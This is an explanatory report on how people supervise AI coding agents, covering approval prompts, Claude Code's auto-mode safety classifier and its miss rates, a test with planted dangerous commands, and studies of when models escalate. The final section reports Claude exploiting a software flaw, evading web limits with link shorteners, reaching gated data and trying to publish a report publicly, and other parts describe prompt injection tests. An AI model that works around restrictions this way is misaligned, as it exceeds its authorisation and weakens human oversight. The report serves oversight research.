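Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the figure as 97%.

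If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%, so these rates don't prove that people were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that people read plans more closely than single commands. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because people can reject a plan for reasons other than danger.

Many users bypass some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So a system that prompts for every action can end up less supervised than one that prompts rarely.

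In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, most participants found supervising the agents demanding even when their own workload had fallen.

### A classifier in place of most prompts

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, leaves most approvals to software. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project, because the developer can review and undo them later. A second language model checks the rest, including commands and web requests, for actions that destroy data, send data elsewhere, weaken security or go beyond what the user authorised. It does the same job as a Blocker, but works from written rules and the user's requests instead of a supervisor's past vetoes.

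A blocked action usually doesn't lead to a prompt. Claude receives the reason for the block and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a user interface.

The review starts with a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then re-examines whatever the first one flags. Anthropic measured both checks on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

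| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions the classifier misses. If an agent took 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the quick check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and let through about one dangerous one. Both checks together would block about 40 harmless actions and let through about two dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses so that the agent could keep working.

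The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

The coding tool Cursor has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from the company's own work, plus artificial dangerous ones, and ran cases repeatedly to find inconsistent decisions. Their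 figures show that the classifier saves effort, but they don't establish that it is safe because they don't include how often it allows actions it should block.

### A test with 1,053 planted commands

To compare its classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a planted, clearly dangerous command appeared in one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

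| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline fits the research on vigilance, but fatigue explains only part of the testers' low block rate, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Reviewers like these would miss most dangerous commands even if they saw far fewer prompts. Turan's computer model of a tired reviewer, by contrast, assumed that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

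Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making it the default for most individual and team plans. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers protecting their own files might read more carefully. The gap is so large that the result would probably hold anyway, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a careful reviewer would catch. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

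Data from real use suggest the same but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model judged how serious the harm was.

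Two outside companies tested the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

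The classifier contributed little to the prompt injection result, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even without permission checks. Automatic review made more difference in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the model GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

### From approving actions to watching the work

Experienced users were already approving fewer actions before auto mode existed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February, newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks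 a question or is interrupted.)

These users seem to have moved towards human-gated control. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections. The study doesn't measure how much time people spend watching, so it can't show whether their total burden fell.

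The reasons for interrupting also provide little evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by when Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting can redirect a long task but can't undo a command that has already run.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude mostly stopped to find out what the user wanted or to get information. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

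Agents can answer some of their questions without asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives the example of coding agents that ask a developer how a program should behave when the answer is already in the program's tests. In the paper's mathematical model, an agent with no other work should count its failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent with other work may do better to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits.

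Anthropic's study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A system that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions. But it would first have to recognise them, and the estimate relies on Claude's judgment of each action.

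### Do language models know when to escalate?

*Act or Escalate?* tested whether language models hand decisions to a person at sensible times. Eight models predicted human decisions taken from real records: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, which of two films someone would prefer, and whom people would save in a driving dilemma. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision to a person.

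The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical predictor was in similar cases, then found the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. If a wrong action is treated as four times as bad as asking, the expected-cost rule puts that point at 75%. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, so the model tended to act even when its prediction was little better than chance, and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so a designer who replaces one model with another can unknowingly change how often people have to answer.

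Without the accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own confidence, and most were overconfident. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

Two changes to the instructions helped, mainly when combined. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating when a mistake counted as four times as bad as escalating.

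| Model | Original instructions | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 64% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 76% | 73% | 87% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the expected-cost rule worked better still. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases, even on the film task, which was not part of its training.

But the training taught the model to apply the rule, not to judge its own reliability. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. It then chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases when a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as asking. An agent about to run an unfamiliar command seldom has a reliable accuracy figure.

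*Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes a Bayesian method that updates an agent's estimate of its chance of success as it writes, based on signs of uncertainty in its choice of words. If the estimate falls too low, the method hands the task to a stronger model. In a test with 257 programming tasks, a simplified version handed over 37% of them, which raised success from 62% to 75%. The stronger model alone solved 81%.

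The method works less well when the agent is confidently wrong, because the agent then hands over fewer tasks even though it needs more help. In a simulation where 30% of the failures looked like successes, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The method hands tasks to another model, so these results don't show how well it would work for deciding when to interrupt a person.

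### Judging an action and taking it

An agent may also recognise that it should ask and then fail to do so. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and similar tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving such a file to the bin is reasonable, but deleting it permanently is riskier because the user can't get it back.

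In the first part of the test, ten language models saw a proposed action and chose to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In the second, they had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools and could ask the user at any point. Every model asked less often when doing the task than when judging the action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed with human judges more often than any other model, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

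Pochampally can't say what caused the drop, because the two parts differed in several ways. For instance, when the models did the task themselves, they didn't see a proposed action and nothing mentioned permission. But the result is a warning to companies that test an agent's caution by showing it actions to judge.

Three of the models did much better when given a written policy stating when to ask, making the right choice in at least 97% of cases. Their few errors were all unnecessary questions. Clear written permissions may therefore reduce both needless prompts and unauthorised actions, but someone has to specify them in advance, and many real requests are as vague as "clean up my files".

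The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it can act on the answer. When a model asked simply for permission and the user replied "yes", it went on to act in 97.5% of cases, but when it asked about timing and got the same reply, it acted in only a third, because "yes" doesn't tell an agent when to act. A badly worded question can therefore lead the agent to interrupt the user again.

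### When an agent works around a restriction

Another problem is that agents sometimes look for ways around barriers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude did this on real systems. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. In other cases it submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

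When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs Claude to find another way to do the task. This saves human effort only because Claude usually finds a safe one. The same persistence can lead to a second dangerous action. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead, but the classifier stopped it.

The limit of three consecutive blocks gives only partial protection against this. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts in a row, and each has an independent 11% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one gets through is about 30%. The limit also counts only blocked actions, so a workaround that the classifier misses doesn't bring the user back.

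Anthropic also removed access instead of adding approvals. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent without a connection can't submit a form on a real website, so nobody has to watch for it. But this doesn't work when the agent's job requires the web.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope with the user before they start, which is when people seem to pay most attention. It also recommends that agents save checkpoints so that developers can undo unwanted changes, which makes it less important to catch every mistake in advance. Checkpoints work well for files and code, but they can't take back an email or recover data that has leaked.
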